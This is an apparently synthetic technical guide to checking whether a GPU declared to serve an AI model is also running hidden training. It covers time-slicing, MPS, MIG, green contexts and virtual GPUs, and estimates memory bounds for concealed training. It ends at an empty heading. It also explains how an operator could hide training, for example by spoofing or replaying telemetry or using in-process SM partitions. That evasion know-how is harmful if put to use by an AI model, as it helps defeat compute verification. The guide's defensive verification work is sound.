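# Detecting hidden AI training on a GPU shared with inference: partitioning, time-slicing and chip telemetry

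## Training and serving on one chip, and what a verifier needs to know

Companies use graphics processing units (GPUs) to train AI models and then run them for users. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Serving, or inference, runs a finished model without changing its weights. One GPU can do both at once. To detect hidden training, a verifier uses the chip's power draw and other measurements to judge whether a GPU that is supposed to be serving is also training.

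A company might tell an inspector that one of its data-center GPUs serves a chatbot and does nothing else. The chatbot's model stays in the GPU's memory and requests arrive all day, but the arithmetic units are busy for only a small part of each second. A second program could use the remaining time to train another model, and users might notice only slightly slower replies. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, set up a small version of this case on one NVIDIA H200. Training ran as a second process beside the declared inference, with a target share of a quarter, a half or three quarters. The experiment shows that training and inference can share a real chip, but the model had only 168 million weights, so it doesn't show how this would look at commercial scale.

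The operator is the party that runs the chip. The declaration is the operator's statement of what the chip runs, and the verifier is the party that checks the declaration without trusting it.

### The parts of the chip

Most of an NVIDIA GPU's computing happens in its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), compute units that share the same fast memory. An H100, a widely used data-center GPU, has 132 SMs. Each SM contains tensor cores, which multiply matrices, and CUDA cores, which handle simpler work such as sums and element-by-element functions (*How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling*, 2026). By the figures in *GPUs for LLMs*, an H100's tensor cores together perform about thirty times as many operations per second as its CUDA cores. Almost all of a language model's heavy arithmetic therefore runs on the tensor cores, in both training and serving.

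The weights sit in high-bandwidth memory, outside the SMs, with small caches in between. Baseten's *3.1 GPU Architecture* lists 256 kilobytes of cache for each SM of an H100 and 50 megabytes shared by the whole chip. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 16 gigabytes, about three hundred times the shared cache. The chip therefore has to fetch the weights from memory again on every pass through the model, which is why serving leaves so much arithmetic capacity idle.

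All the SMs also share one power supply. The GPU draws idle power whether or not it computes, and active power that varies with the units at work. *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (2025) uses this split to divide a chip's power consumption among several jobs. When total power reaches the chip's limit, the chip lowers its clock and every job slows down. Schieffer, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading*, found such interference even between hardware partitions with their own SMs and memory. A hidden job cannot avoid drawing on this shared supply, but a single power reading gives the verifier only the combined power of the hidden and declared jobs.

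### What each kind of work demands

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples and the program measures its error. In the backward pass, the program works back through the model's layers and computes a gradient for each weight, which describes how the error would change if that weight changed. The optimizer update then uses the gradients to change the weights. Serving has only a forward pass.

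The forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out. For a model with P weights and a batch of T tokens, then:

operations per training step ≈ 2PT + 4PT = 6PT

A training batch usually holds thousands of tokens, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic with each weight it fetches, and both the forward and backward passes can keep the tensor cores busy. The optimizer update reads each weight along with its gradient and usually some running averages, does only a few operations on them and writes the results back. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) expects memory bandwidth to limit this phase, which would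 explain why it draws less power than the two passes. In the paper's recordings of an H200's supply current, the update was the clearest sign of training.

Serving a language model has two phases. During prefill, the chip reads the user's prompt. It can process all the prompt's tokens together, so compute limits the speed, and the load resembles the forward pass of training. During decode, the chip writes the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip must read all the weights from memory again for every new token in a conversation, so memory bandwidth becomes the limit.

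How much compute decode leaves idle follows from a short calculation. Suppose the chip answers B conversations together, moves W bytes per second from memory and performs F operations per second. With two-byte weights, one round of decoding, which adds one token to each conversation, needs:

- 2P / W seconds to read the weights
- 2PB / F seconds to do the arithmetic

The two times are equal when B = F / W. For an H100, which can perform 990 trillion operations and read 3.4 trillion bytes per second, B is a little under 300 conversations. Below that number, the tensor cores wait for memory. With the 8-billion-weight model, reading takes about 4.7 milliseconds per round, while the arithmetic for 32 conversations takes about 0.5 milliseconds. The tensor cores are therefore idle for almost nine tenths of the time.

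The ratio F / W varies with the memory fitted to a chip, but it has risen a good deal since the V100. The first two columns of figures come from Schieffer and colleagues, and the last column is the quotient of those two.

| GPU | 16-bit tensor throughput (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| V100 | 130 | 1.1 | 118 |
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 |
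| H100, 144 GB version | 1,000 | 4.9 | 204 |
| B200 | 2,500 | 8.0 | 313 |

The calculation leaves out the stored context of each conversation, which takes up memory and which the chip must also read, so an operator cannot keep adding conversations until the tensor cores are fully used. Idle arithmetic capacity also does not translate directly into room for training, because training needs memory and bandwidth too.

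Operators pay for the whole chip, so they have a reason to keep it busy. Schieffer and colleagues treat underuse as a cost problem and sharing as the remedy, whether through hardware partitions, concurrent processes or rapid switching. Sharing can also save energy. In measurements on a GPU with a 250-watt power cap, *Energy Efficient Scheduling of AI/ML Workloads on Multi Instance GPUs* (2026) reports that once jobs occupied four of the chip's seven slices, jobs on the other three added a negligible amount to total power. Because honest operators have good reasons to run a second job on a serving chip, its presence alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing. A verifier who relies on total power could also miss a hidden job on a chip that is already fairly full, because the job may barely change the reading.

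### Why rules might permit serving and restrict training

Training can produce more capable models, while serving lets people use existing ones. A government that fears what the next models could do, but wants to keep the benefits of current ones, therefore has a reason to restrict training but allow serving.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that follows this pattern. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. People could keep using existing AI. Inspectors would first determine whether a chip is running inference on an existing model or training a new one.

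A single H100 running at half its peak would need about 230 days to reach the threshold of 10^22 operations and over sixty years to reach that of 10^24. But ten thousand H100s, each using a tenth of its peak for hidden training, would pass 10^24 in about twelve days. The operator would have to make them work together on one model, and a verifier could also look for the resulting traffic between chips. Even so, a modest hidden share on each chip is worth finding if the operator has many chips.

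Other proposals set different limits. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log GPU-hours by type of workload, and would slow AI development by changing each type's share. In their example, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checks that chips run only inference, which could support a coordinated pause on training, from checks that training stays within agreed limits, which would let some training continue but are arguably harder to build. Lui warns against relying entirely on inference-only checks. Under either approach, a serving log that conceals training would be false.

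Rivals have little reason to accept limits that they cannot check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state that holds back while others carry on may put itself at a strategic disadvantage. An operator's code and models are trade secrets, and sometimes security secrets, which makes it hard to check compliance by inspecting them directly. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore call in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* for claims about computing that outsiders can verify while the chip owner's data stay private. Power draw and memory use are attractive measurements because they reveal the physical effects of a computation but little of its content.

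Serving and training also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training uses the scores. Producing the attempts is inference, and it makes up a large fraction of the work, as *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* observes. A chip that never performs a backward pass may therefore still contribute to training elsewhere. Measurements on that chip can show that no weights changed there, but not that the chip took no part in training.

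### Three separate questions

A verifier looking at the chatbot's GPU may want to know whether any undeclared work is running, whether that work is training, and how much of it there is. Treating these three questions as one causes much confusion.

An operator might use spare capacity for undeclared work other than training, such as converting video, and an agreement could allow small training runs that the operator reports. Kimpson therefore separates detecting undeclared work from detecting training. A detector that compares the chip with recordings of its declared work can flag undeclared work, but its alarm doesn't show whether that work was training. A detector that has learned from examples of training can help determine that, but it can misclassify legitimate work unlike its examples.

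One of Kimpson's runs carried out training but discarded every update, so the model never changed. The detector flagged every window of it, just as it flagged real training. The supply current reveals the kind of computation on the chip, but finding out whether the operator produced a better model requires further investigation.

A verifier needs separate evidence of how much training took place. Kimpson counts a five-second window as training if it contains at least one complete optimizer update, which is a sensible rule for testing a detector but doesn't give a total to compare with a treaty's threshold. An estimate could start from Rahman and Tajdari's point that training takes about three times the energy of inference for the same number of tokens, because of the backward pass. But a verifier seldom knows how many tokens a hidden job has processed, and a small job can use less energy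 than the ordinary variation in serving.

### Who controls the measurements

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the allocation of compute to training or inference among the things inspectors can verify today or in the near future. Whether this is realistic depends largely on who controls the machine that reports the measurements. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two settings.

In one case, a cloud provider watches a tenant who rents the GPU. The tenant chooses which programs to run, while the provider controls the hardware, the host's operating system and the layer that divides the machine among customers. The provider can read the chip's counters and knows what share of the chip it has rented out. It also has billing records and other data collected for business reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates monitoring from such records as deployable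 now, and rates workload classification the same way where the parties cooperate. The provider's remaining problem is a tenant who disguises training as another workload.

In the other setting, an outside verifier watches an operator who owns the chip and controls all of its software, as in a treaty between rival states. This is much harder because the operator decides how jobs share the chip, and the operator's software reads the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp note that this software could report made-up values, or replay readings from permitted work while hidden training runs. A better classifier would not prevent this. Rahman and Tajdari rule it out by assuming that the operator cannot switch off or alter the counters, and cannot feed false readings into the verifier's channel. Both assumptions would need protections built into the hardware, so their detection rates apply to a hostile operator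 only if those protections exist and work.

Alternatively, the verifier can bring its own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the cables of the GPU's auxiliary power supply, and Kimpson used the same kind of probe. In Kimpson's setup, the operator may run any software but cannot touch the sensor. The probe gives the verifier one fast signal that the operator's software cannot rewrite, but not the chip's separate readings of memory use, clock speed and temperature. The verifier also needs physical access to the machine, probably with inspectors on site continuously, and some way to protect the probe from tampering.

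## Find out how the chip is being shared

A verifier should start by finding out how the operator has divided the chip. A serving job and a training job can each have their own SMs, run at the same time on the same SMs, or take turns using the whole GPU. The arrangement limits how much training can fit and determines whether the verifier can get separate readings for each job. Some arrangements require administrator rights and are clearly visible in the chip's configuration, while others can be set up with a few lines of code in an ordinary program.

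Most of the checks use nvidia-smi, the command-line tool that comes with NVIDIA's driver, or NVML, the library it is built on. If a hostile operator controls that software, the checks mainly test whether the operator's account is consistent.

### Time-slicing

By default, two ordinary programs share an NVIDIA GPU by time-slicing. The driver gives the whole chip to one program for a few milliseconds, then interrupts it and gives the chip to the other. Each program has a context, which holds its memory allocations and other state, and switching between contexts is called a context switch. Red Hat's *GPU Timeslicing* lists turns of 2, 10 and 30 milliseconds, which the operator can choose with an nvidia-smi command.

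Time-slicing gives every process an equal share of the GPU's time, according to NVIDIA's guide *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*. (Kubernetes is software that many data centers use to assign jobs to machines.) A job or customer can therefore get more time by running more processes. If an operator runs three training processes beside one serving process and all four stay busy, training gets about three quarters of the chip's time.

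Switching between time-sliced jobs slows a GPU only slightly, so a verifier can't count on the overhead to reveal a hidden job. CERN's *Efficient Access to Shared GPU Resources* (2023) compared time-sliced GPUs with direct access and found a performance loss of under 0.5% when only one process used the chip. With two processes, the loss was about 6% for 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, 3% for 16-bit arithmetic, and 1.37% for 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, which is the closest of these to a language model's load. The loss was no greater with four or eight processes. CERN could not explain why it depends on the number format. Users are more likely to notice the wait while the other job runs than the switching overhead.

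Time-slicing doesn't divide memory or guarantee either job a share of it. A waiting process normally keeps its data on the GPU, so both jobs have to fit there together, and one can take most of the space. Each context still has its own address space (NVIDIA, 2025), so one program cannot simply read another's data.

A shared GPU usually has more than one entry in its process list. For each process, nvidia-smi prints a process number, the memory in use and a type, which is C for compute. Kubernetes can also add "-SHARED" to a machine's GPU label when an administrator sets up time-slicing. A time-sliced GPU may lack this suffix, though, because NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* also describes an option that leaves the label unchanged, and an operator can time-slice without Kubernetes.

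An administrator can rule out time-slicing between programs by setting the GPU's compute mode to EXCLUSIVE_PROCESS, which allows only one process at a time. The setting takes effect immediately and lasts until the next reboot, according to NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi. It doesn't prevent sharing through MPS, so a verifier who requires it still can't rule out all sharing.

### Multi-Process Service

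Under MPS, kernels (functions that run on the GPU) from several processes can be on the chip at the same time. NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* lists three components: a control daemon, which is a background program that manages the service; a server, which holds the connection to the GPU; and client code inside the standard driver library. Once the operator has started the daemon, a new GPU program connects to it through this library, and the daemon launches a server if none is running. The server runs the program's work along with that of its other clients. Programs don't need to be changed to use MPS.

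Under MPS, only the MPS server occupies the GPU, so exclusive-process mode admits the server and all of its clients. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* recommends the mode because it keeps a second server off the chip. Kubernetes turns the mode on automatically, according to its *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service*. A verifier who finds a GPU in exclusive-process mode should look for MPS before concluding that the chip runs a single job.

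The operator can cap the share of SMs that each client uses, but the cap doesn't reserve any SMs. A client capped at 30% may run on any 30% of the SMs, and on different ones from moment to moment. Kernels from two clients may run on the same SM. NVIDIA suggests, as one option, capping each of *n* clients at 100% / 0.5*n* so that clients can use capacity that others leave idle. With two clients, the formula gives each a cap of 100%, so neither is limited.

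Caps are also easy to change. The simplest kind is fixed while a program runs, but the operator can choose a new value at each launch. Another kind can change while the program runs. A verifier's reading of a cap is therefore weak evidence of its value the next day.

MPS clients have separate address spaces, but by default they share memory capacity, memory bandwidth and caches. A fatal GPU fault in one client affects every client on that chip, and the server accepts no new clients until all the affected ones have exited. A training job that crashes could therefore also stop the declared service. The server would log the process numbers of the affected clients, which could help a verifier investigate an unexplained outage.

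Setting up MPS doesn't always require administrator rights. NVIDIA's *Common Tasks* gives one procedure for an ordinary user to run their own programs through MPS, and another, which needs root (the administrator account), to run every user's programs through it.

#### Newer kinds of MPS partition

Version 13.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, added a firmer way to divide a chip under MPS, called static SM partitions, according to NVIDIA's announcement of the release. The operator starts the daemon in a special mode and builds partitions out of chunks, which have 8 SMs each on the H100's generation and later ones. A program won't start unless its partition is named beforehand. Programs in other partitions can't use its SMs, even when those SMs are idle. The operator can't remove a partition while a program is using it.

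For a verifier, a static partition is better evidence than a cap because it fixes which jobs can use which SMs. The verifier needs the SM count rather than the number of chunks, because SMs that don't fit into a chunk may go to one of the partitions. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a partition of two chunks ends up with 28 SMs instead of 16. The jobs still compete for memory bandwidth.

Memory-locality partitions, which NVIDIA's newer documents call locality domains, are also new in CUDA 13.1. They split each B200 or B300 into two devices along the boundary between its two dies, to keep each computation close to the memory it uses. A B200 normally has 148 SMs, and each partition has 70, so the split leaves eight unused. According to NVIDIA's introduction to the feature, it needs no administrator rights, and one partition's work may interfere with the other's. nvidia-smi doesn't list the two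 devices, so an inspector has to query the MPS daemon to see them.

The third addition, in CUDA 13.4, lets an administrator limit the GPU memory of a cgroup, which is a set of processes that Linux manages together, such as everything in one container. NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Memory Partitioning* describes a soft limit and a hard limit. A request that would exceed the hard limit fails. Between the two limits, a process is borrowing memory, and MPS may terminate it if another process needs its guaranteed share. The daemon logs these evictions.

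Once such limits are active, memory queries from inside the container return figures based on the limit instead of the physical memory. For example, if the operator gives a serving container a hard limit of 40 GB on an 80 GB chip, an inspector who asks CUDA for the total memory from inside that container gets 40 GB, with no sign of the other 40 GB. The inspector should run the query on the host and also read the limits, which any user can do.

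#### What MPS leaves behind

The most dependable sign of MPS is in the machine's ordinary process list, where the daemon and server appear as nvidia-cuda-mps-control and nvidia-cuda-mps-server. The GPU process list from nvidia-smi is less consistent. According to NVIDIA's MPS documentation, it shows the server in place of its clients, but an example in NVIDIA's hardware-partitioning guide lists the clients too, with the type M+C. A user who posted *Type M+C in nvidia-smi output* on NVIDIA's developer forum was running MPS on eight GPUs and saw M+C on only one, while the processes on the other seven had the plain type C. A verifier who sees only C entries therefore still has to look for the daemon.

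MPS can also list its own clients. Its newest control interface, MPS v3, prints each client's process number and the command that started it. One sample entry in NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Interface* is "python train.py". An operator hiding a training job would presumably choose another name, so the list is more useful for counting jobs than for identifying them. The daemon and servers write their logs to a standard directory by default, but the audit log is off by default. An agreement that relies on the audit log would have to require operators to turn it on in advance.

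### Multi-Instance GPU

MIG divides the hardware itself. NVIDIA introduced it with the A100's generation and now offers it on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips. It splits an A100 or H100 into seven compute slices, each with about a seventh of the available SMs, and eight memory slices, each with about an eighth of the memory's capacity, bandwidth and cache. The operator combines slices into GPU instances. Each instance has its own route through the memory system, including its own cache banks and memory controllers, so a job that saturates its memory doesn't slow jobs in other instances.

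The name of an instance gives its size. In "3g.40gb", 3g stands for three compute slices and 40gb for 40 gigabytes of memory. The operator has to choose from a fixed list of profiles. These are the main ones on an 80 GB A100 or H100:

| Profile | Share of compute slices | Share of memory | Most that fit on one chip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1g.10gb | 1/7 | 1/8 | 7 |
| 1g.20gb | 1/7 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 2g.20gb | 2/7 | 1/4 | 3 |
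| 3g.40gb | 3/7 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4g.40gb | 4/7 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 7g.80gb | all | all | 1 |

The memory figure in a profile's name depends on the chip. The profile with three compute slices and half the memory is 3g.20gb on a 40 GB A100 and 3g.71gb on an H200. Some combinations of profiles also waste capacity. For example, two 3g.40gb instances use all of the memory, so no other instance can use the one remaining compute slice.

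A GPU instance can contain several compute instances, which have separate SMs but share the instance's memory. Their names then include a prefix. For example, 1c.3g.40gb is a compute instance with one of the three compute slices of a 3g.40gb GPU instance. By default, each GPU instance has one compute instance, and the name has no prefix.

To set up MIG, an administrator turns on MIG mode, creates the GPU instances, creates compute instances inside them, and starts each program with the identifier of the instance it should use. No GPU program can run on the chip until the instances exist. Turning the mode on or off always takes administrator rights. Creating and deleting instances does too by default, but the administrator can let ordinary users do it by changing a file permission. According to NVIDIA's instructions for the B300, enabling MIG, creating a layout and checking it should take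 about 15 minutes.

On an A100, turning on MIG mode requires a GPU reset, and the mode then survives reboots. An H100 needs no reset, but the mode lasts only while the driver stays loaded. On either chip, the instances disappear at a reboot and the operator has to create them again. While MIG mode is on, the operator can create and delete instances without resetting the chip, as long as no program is using the instances being changed.

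NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations* tells administrators to stop monitoring services such as DCGM, which collects many of the readings a verifier would want, before enabling MIG. A gap in the telemetry may therefore have an innocent cause, but the layout may have changed during the gap. On an H100, the lack of a reset in the log doesn't show that the layout stayed the same.

MIG is the easiest sharing mode to identify. nvidia-smi lists every instance with its profile and its own identifier, and another command gives its position on the chip. The GPU process list has columns for each process's GPU instance and compute instance, and NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* lists both numbers as fields in the process record. Instances still share the chip's power supply, so they can slow each other down. MIG also restricts communication between GPUs, which makes it harder to spread large training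 runs over many instances.

However, a confirmed layout shows only the size of each instance. Each instance can run its own MPS server, whose client limit scales with the instance's size. Kubernetes can also time-slice an instance, and the machine's label may then be "A100-SXM4-40GB-MIG-1g.5gb-SHARED". If an operator declares that a 4g.40gb instance is used for serving, the verifier still has to check whether training is running inside it.

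### Green contexts

Green contexts divide the SMs within a single process. The program gets the available SMs from CUDA, splits them into groups and creates a context for each group. Work sent to one context can then run only on that context's SMs. An example in NVIDIA's *Green Contexts* gives one context 16 SMs and another 8, with about a dozen added lines of code and no changes to the kernels.

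The feature is intended for servers that must answer users quickly. They can reserve some SMs for urgent work so that a large kernel doesn't occupy the whole chip and make an urgent one wait. But one program could also use it to serve a model on most of the chip and train another on the rest. Both workloads would still share the process's memory. NVIDIA also warns that two kernels on separate SMs aren't guaranteed to run at the same time, since they can still wait for each other in a shared queue.

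An operator can create green contexts while the program runs, without a daemon or administrator rights. The GPU process list shows one process of type C, as it would for honest serving. A program can also run two jobs at once without green contexts by using CUDA streams, which are independent queues of work within a process. Streams don't let the operator choose which SMs each job uses, but they are just as invisible from outside.

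To find such an arrangement, a verifier has to look inside the process. The verifier can read the program's source code and confirm that the running program matches it, or run a profiler, a tool that records a program's GPU activity. NVIDIA's profiler Nsight Systems shows a separate timeline for each green context and, since late 2025, the SMs assigned to it. Both methods expose trade secrets and require the operator's cooperation, so a verifier who sees a single serving process will often be unable to rule out a second job inside it.

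Operators can also divide a GPU with tools that NVIDIA didn't make. Bakita and Anderson built nvtaskset for systems with strict deadlines. It divides an NVIDIA GPU's SMs among programs without changing the programs, the driver or the hardware. In their tests, it added less than a microsecond of overhead and enforced its partitions more strictly than MPS. Because such tools exist, evidence against every official sharing mode doesn't prove that the chip is undivided.

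### Virtual GPUs and AMD's partitions

Cloud providers often rent out virtual machines, which a program called a hypervisor runs on a shared physical computer. Each virtual machine can have a virtual GPU that looks to its user like an ordinary one. Each NVIDIA virtual GPU keeps a fixed part of the physical GPU's memory for as long as it exists. It can share the whole chip with other virtual GPUs by time-slicing, have a MIG instance to itself, or share an instance by time-slicing.

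On time-sliced virtual GPUs, the scheduling policy affects how much time a hidden training job could get. NVIDIA's *Scheduling Policies* describes three policies. Under the default, best effort, an idle virtual machine's turns go to the active ones, so a training machine could use nearly all the time that a serving machine leaves free. Equal share gives every running machine the same fraction of time whatever its load, and fixed share gives each a set fraction even when the others are idle. Both of these policies limit the time available for training. Changing the policy for existing virtual GPUs requires restarting the software that manages them.

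A verifier has to confirm all this on the physical host, because a user inside one virtual machine sees only that machine's GPU. NVIDIA's *Changing Scheduling Behavior for Time-Sliced vGPUs* describes how to view the scheduling settings with nvidia-smi or, on Linux-based hypervisors, in the system log.

AMD divides its Instinct accelerators by whole compute dies. An MI300X has eight dies, and its four modes (SPX, DPX, QPX and CPX) group them into one, two, four or eight equal logical GPUs. A separate setting determines whether the memory forms one pool or several regions. Changing either setting requires root access and an idle GPU, as AMD's *GPU partitioning* explains, and changing the memory setting also requires a driver reload that affects every GPU in the machine. Each logical GPU appears as a separate device, so a server with eight MI300X chips can list 64 devices. AMD's amd-smi tool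 prints the current mode on the host, but inside a virtual machine it doesn't print the true mode because the hypervisor deliberately hides it. The logical GPUs share one power reading for the whole chip, which is available only through the first logical GPU.

### The same two jobs under three modes

Suppose an operator runs two jobs on an 80 GB A100 with 108 SMs. One serves a model whose 8 billion weights fill 16 GB, and the other trains a different model. The serving job would need about 8 milliseconds to read its weights for each round of decoding if it had the whole chip and its 2 trillion bytes per second of memory bandwidth to itself.

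Under MIG, the operator creates a 3g.40gb instance with 42 SMs for training and a 4g.40gb instance with 56 SMs for serving. The A100's other ten SMs are unavailable in MIG mode. Each job has 40 GB of memory and half the bandwidth, so a decoding round now takes about 16 milliseconds. It takes that long even when the training job is idle, because neither instance can borrow from the other. nvidia-smi lists two devices, and each process appears under its own instance number.

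Under MPS, the operator could get roughly the same division by capping training at 43% of the SMs and serving at 57%, or about 46 and 61 SMs. Both jobs share the full 80 GB of memory and compete for the full bandwidth, so a decoding round takes 8 milliseconds or more, depending on what the training job is doing. If the operator removes the caps, training can spread into any SMs that decoding leaves free. Static partitions could restore the exact division of 42 and 56 SMs, since MPS v3 uses chunks of two SMs on an A100, but the jobs would still share bandwidth. nvidia-smi lists one device, with the MPS server and perhaps its two clients.

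With time-slicing, each job has all 108 SMs and the full bandwidth during its turn. If both always have work waiting, each gets about half the time, and a decoding round again averages about 16 milliseconds. Individual delays vary more, because a round either finishes within one turn or waits through a turn of training. nvidia-smi lists one device and two processes of type C, and the machine has no MPS daemon.

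MIG and time-slicing differ most in the compute they leave for training when the inference server is lightly loaded. If the server needs the GPU for only a fifth of the time, a training job under MIG still has 42 SMs. Under time-slicing, it can use the whole chip for the other four fifths, which is equivalent to running about 86 SMs continuously. A verifier who mistook time-slicing for MIG would underestimate the compute available for training by half.

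### Confirming the mode

The verifier should work on the physical host, because a reading taken inside a container or virtual machine can look complete when it isn't. The first step is to establish which GPUs are present and whether MIG or virtual GPUs divide them. The next is to check each instance, or the whole chip if there are none, for an MPS daemon. If one is running, its own lists give the clients and partitions. The GPU process list should be read last, because its meaning depends on the earlier checks. Two compute processes on an undivided chip without MPS are time-slicing, while a single process may still contain several jobs.

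A single inspection shows only how the chip is being shared at that moment. An operator can start a second process or an MPS client within seconds, and can create green contexts at any point in a program's run. Repeated checks at unpredictable times and nvidia-smi's accounting mode both help. Accounting mode tracks each process's use of the GPU over its whole life, so it can reveal jobs that ended before the inspector arrived. However, an administrator has to switch it on and can erase its records, and its list of past processes is unavailable on hosts that run virtual GPUs.

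| Mode | Isolation between jobs | What remains shared | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Separate address spaces and turns; no guaranteed memory | The whole chip, in turn; memory capacity | Several compute processes on one device, and no MPS daemon |
| MPS with caps | Separate address spaces; a ceiling on each job's SMs | SMs, caches, memory bandwidth and, unless limited, capacity | MPS daemon and server in the host's process list; MPS client list |
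| MPS with static partitions | Exclusive SMs | Caches, memory bandwidth and, unless limited, capacity | MPS partition list, with SM counts |
| Memory-locality partitions (B200, B300) | Separate SMs and memory regions, weakly enforced | Power; some interference in memory and speed | MPS device query; nvidia-smi doesn't list them |
| MIG | Separate SMs, cache, memory and bandwidth | Power supply | Instance list in nvidia-smi, then a check for MPS or time-slicing inside each instance |
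| Green contexts | Chosen SMs within one process | The process's memory, bandwidth and caches | Source code or a profiler; process lists show one process |
| Virtual GPUs | Separate virtual machines and fixed memory | SMs in turn, unless MIG divides them | nvidia-smi and system log on the physical host |
| AMD partitions | Separate compute dies; memory depends on the setting | Power and, in some settings, the memory pool | amd-smi on the physical host, not in a virtual machine |

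## Estimate how much training could run beside the serving

Once the verifier knows how the operator has divided the chip, it can estimate the most training that could fit beside the serving. Memory limits the size of the model being trained, the links between chips limit how many can work on one model, and the compute that serving leaves idle limits the training speed. This estimate is an upper bound, and the chip may be doing far less training or none. If even the upper bound is far below the limits in an agreement, the verifier can check other chips instead.

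### Memory

Training a model takes several times as much memory as serving it. The usual recipe is mixed-precision training with an optimizer called Adam. In mixed precision, the program does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and uses them to set the size of each update. Each parameter (another word for a weight) therefore needs:

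| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---:|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 |
| Average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 |
| Average of the squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

A 40 GB partition thus has enough memory to train a model with 40 / 16 = 2.5 billion parameters. For serving, it could hold the 16-bit weights of a model eight times as large, but would have no memory left for conversations.

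The forward pass also produces intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs. Their size grows with the number of tokens in the batch. A program can save memory by keeping only the input to each layer and recomputing the rest, which takes roughly as much computation as one more forward pass. A 2.5-billion-parameter model might have 32 layers and pass 2,560 numbers per token from each layer to the next. With recomputation, a batch of 4,096 tokens would need 4,096 × 2,560 × 32 × 2 bytes, or about 0.7 GB, plus some working space. Activations reduce how much training fits in memory, but an operator short of memory can keep them small.

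The table below shows the largest model, in billions of parameters, that could train in each partition size listed in AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS*. The figures use the 16-byte rule and exclude memory for activations. AWS describes the B300 sizes as preliminary.

| GPU | Smallest instance | Half of the memory | Whole chip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A100, 40 GB | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
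| A100 or H100, 80 GB | 0.6 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| H200 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| B200 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| B300 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 16.9 |

Under MPS or time-slicing, no partition limits the memory available for training, so the verifier has to subtract what serving needs from the GPU's total. Suppose an 80 GB H100 serves a model with 8 billion weights to 32 users, each with 8,000 tokens of conversation. The weights take 16 GB. A typical model of this size stores about 0.13 MB of context per token, so the conversations take about 34 GB. The remaining 30 GB could hold the training of a model with at most 1.9 billion parameters. Serving programs often reserve memory for conversations that haven't started, so the serving process may hold much more than it needs. The verifier should therefore calculate the need from the load.

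#### Sharding and offloading

An operator can spread one training job over several chips so that each chip stores only part of the 16 bytes. This is called sharding. With N chips, the number of bytes per parameter on each one is:

- 4 + 12/N if the chips divide up the 32-bit copy and Adam's averages
- 2 + 14/N if they also divide up the gradients
- 16/N if they divide up the 16-bit weights as well

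With eight 40 GB partitions, the largest trainable model grows from 2.5 billion parameters to 7.3, 10.7 or 20 billion. One chip's memory therefore limits the size of a hidden model only if the verifier can also rule out cooperation between chips.

The operator can also move data to the host computer's memory, which is called offloading. If the 32-bit copy and the averages move there, the chip keeps only four bytes per parameter, and a 40 GB partition could hold a model with 10 billion parameters. The chip then has to send gradients to the host and receive new weights at each step, which slows training.

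#### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs much less memory than full training. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The fixed weights need two bytes each and no gradients, so a model with P fixed parameters and A adapter parameters needs 2P + 16A bytes. An 8-billion-parameter model with an 80-million-parameter adapter needs about 17 GB, compared with 128 GB for full training. If the operator also compresses the fixed weights to four bits each, the total falls to about 5 GB.

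LoRA saves much less computation than memory. The backward pass must still carry the error back through every layer, but it can skip computing gradients for the fixed weights, which is about half of its work. A step on T tokens therefore takes about 4PT operations, compared with 6PT for full training.

LoRA needs even less extra memory if its fixed weights are the ones the chip already serves. *Harvesting Expert-Parallel Bubbles for Fine-Tuning* (Balmau, Banka and colleagues, 2026) describes BubbleTea, a system whose training process reads the serving process's copy of the weights. A standard trainer would load a second copy, which takes 15 GB on each of four GPUs for the 30-billion-parameter model tested in the paper. In the 8-billion-parameter example, sharing the weights would reduce the extra memory to about 1.3 GB for the adapter's data, plus activations. Serving a few more long conversations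 could use as much. A memory check can therefore rule out full training of a large model, but it can't reliably rule out LoRA.

### Communication between partitions

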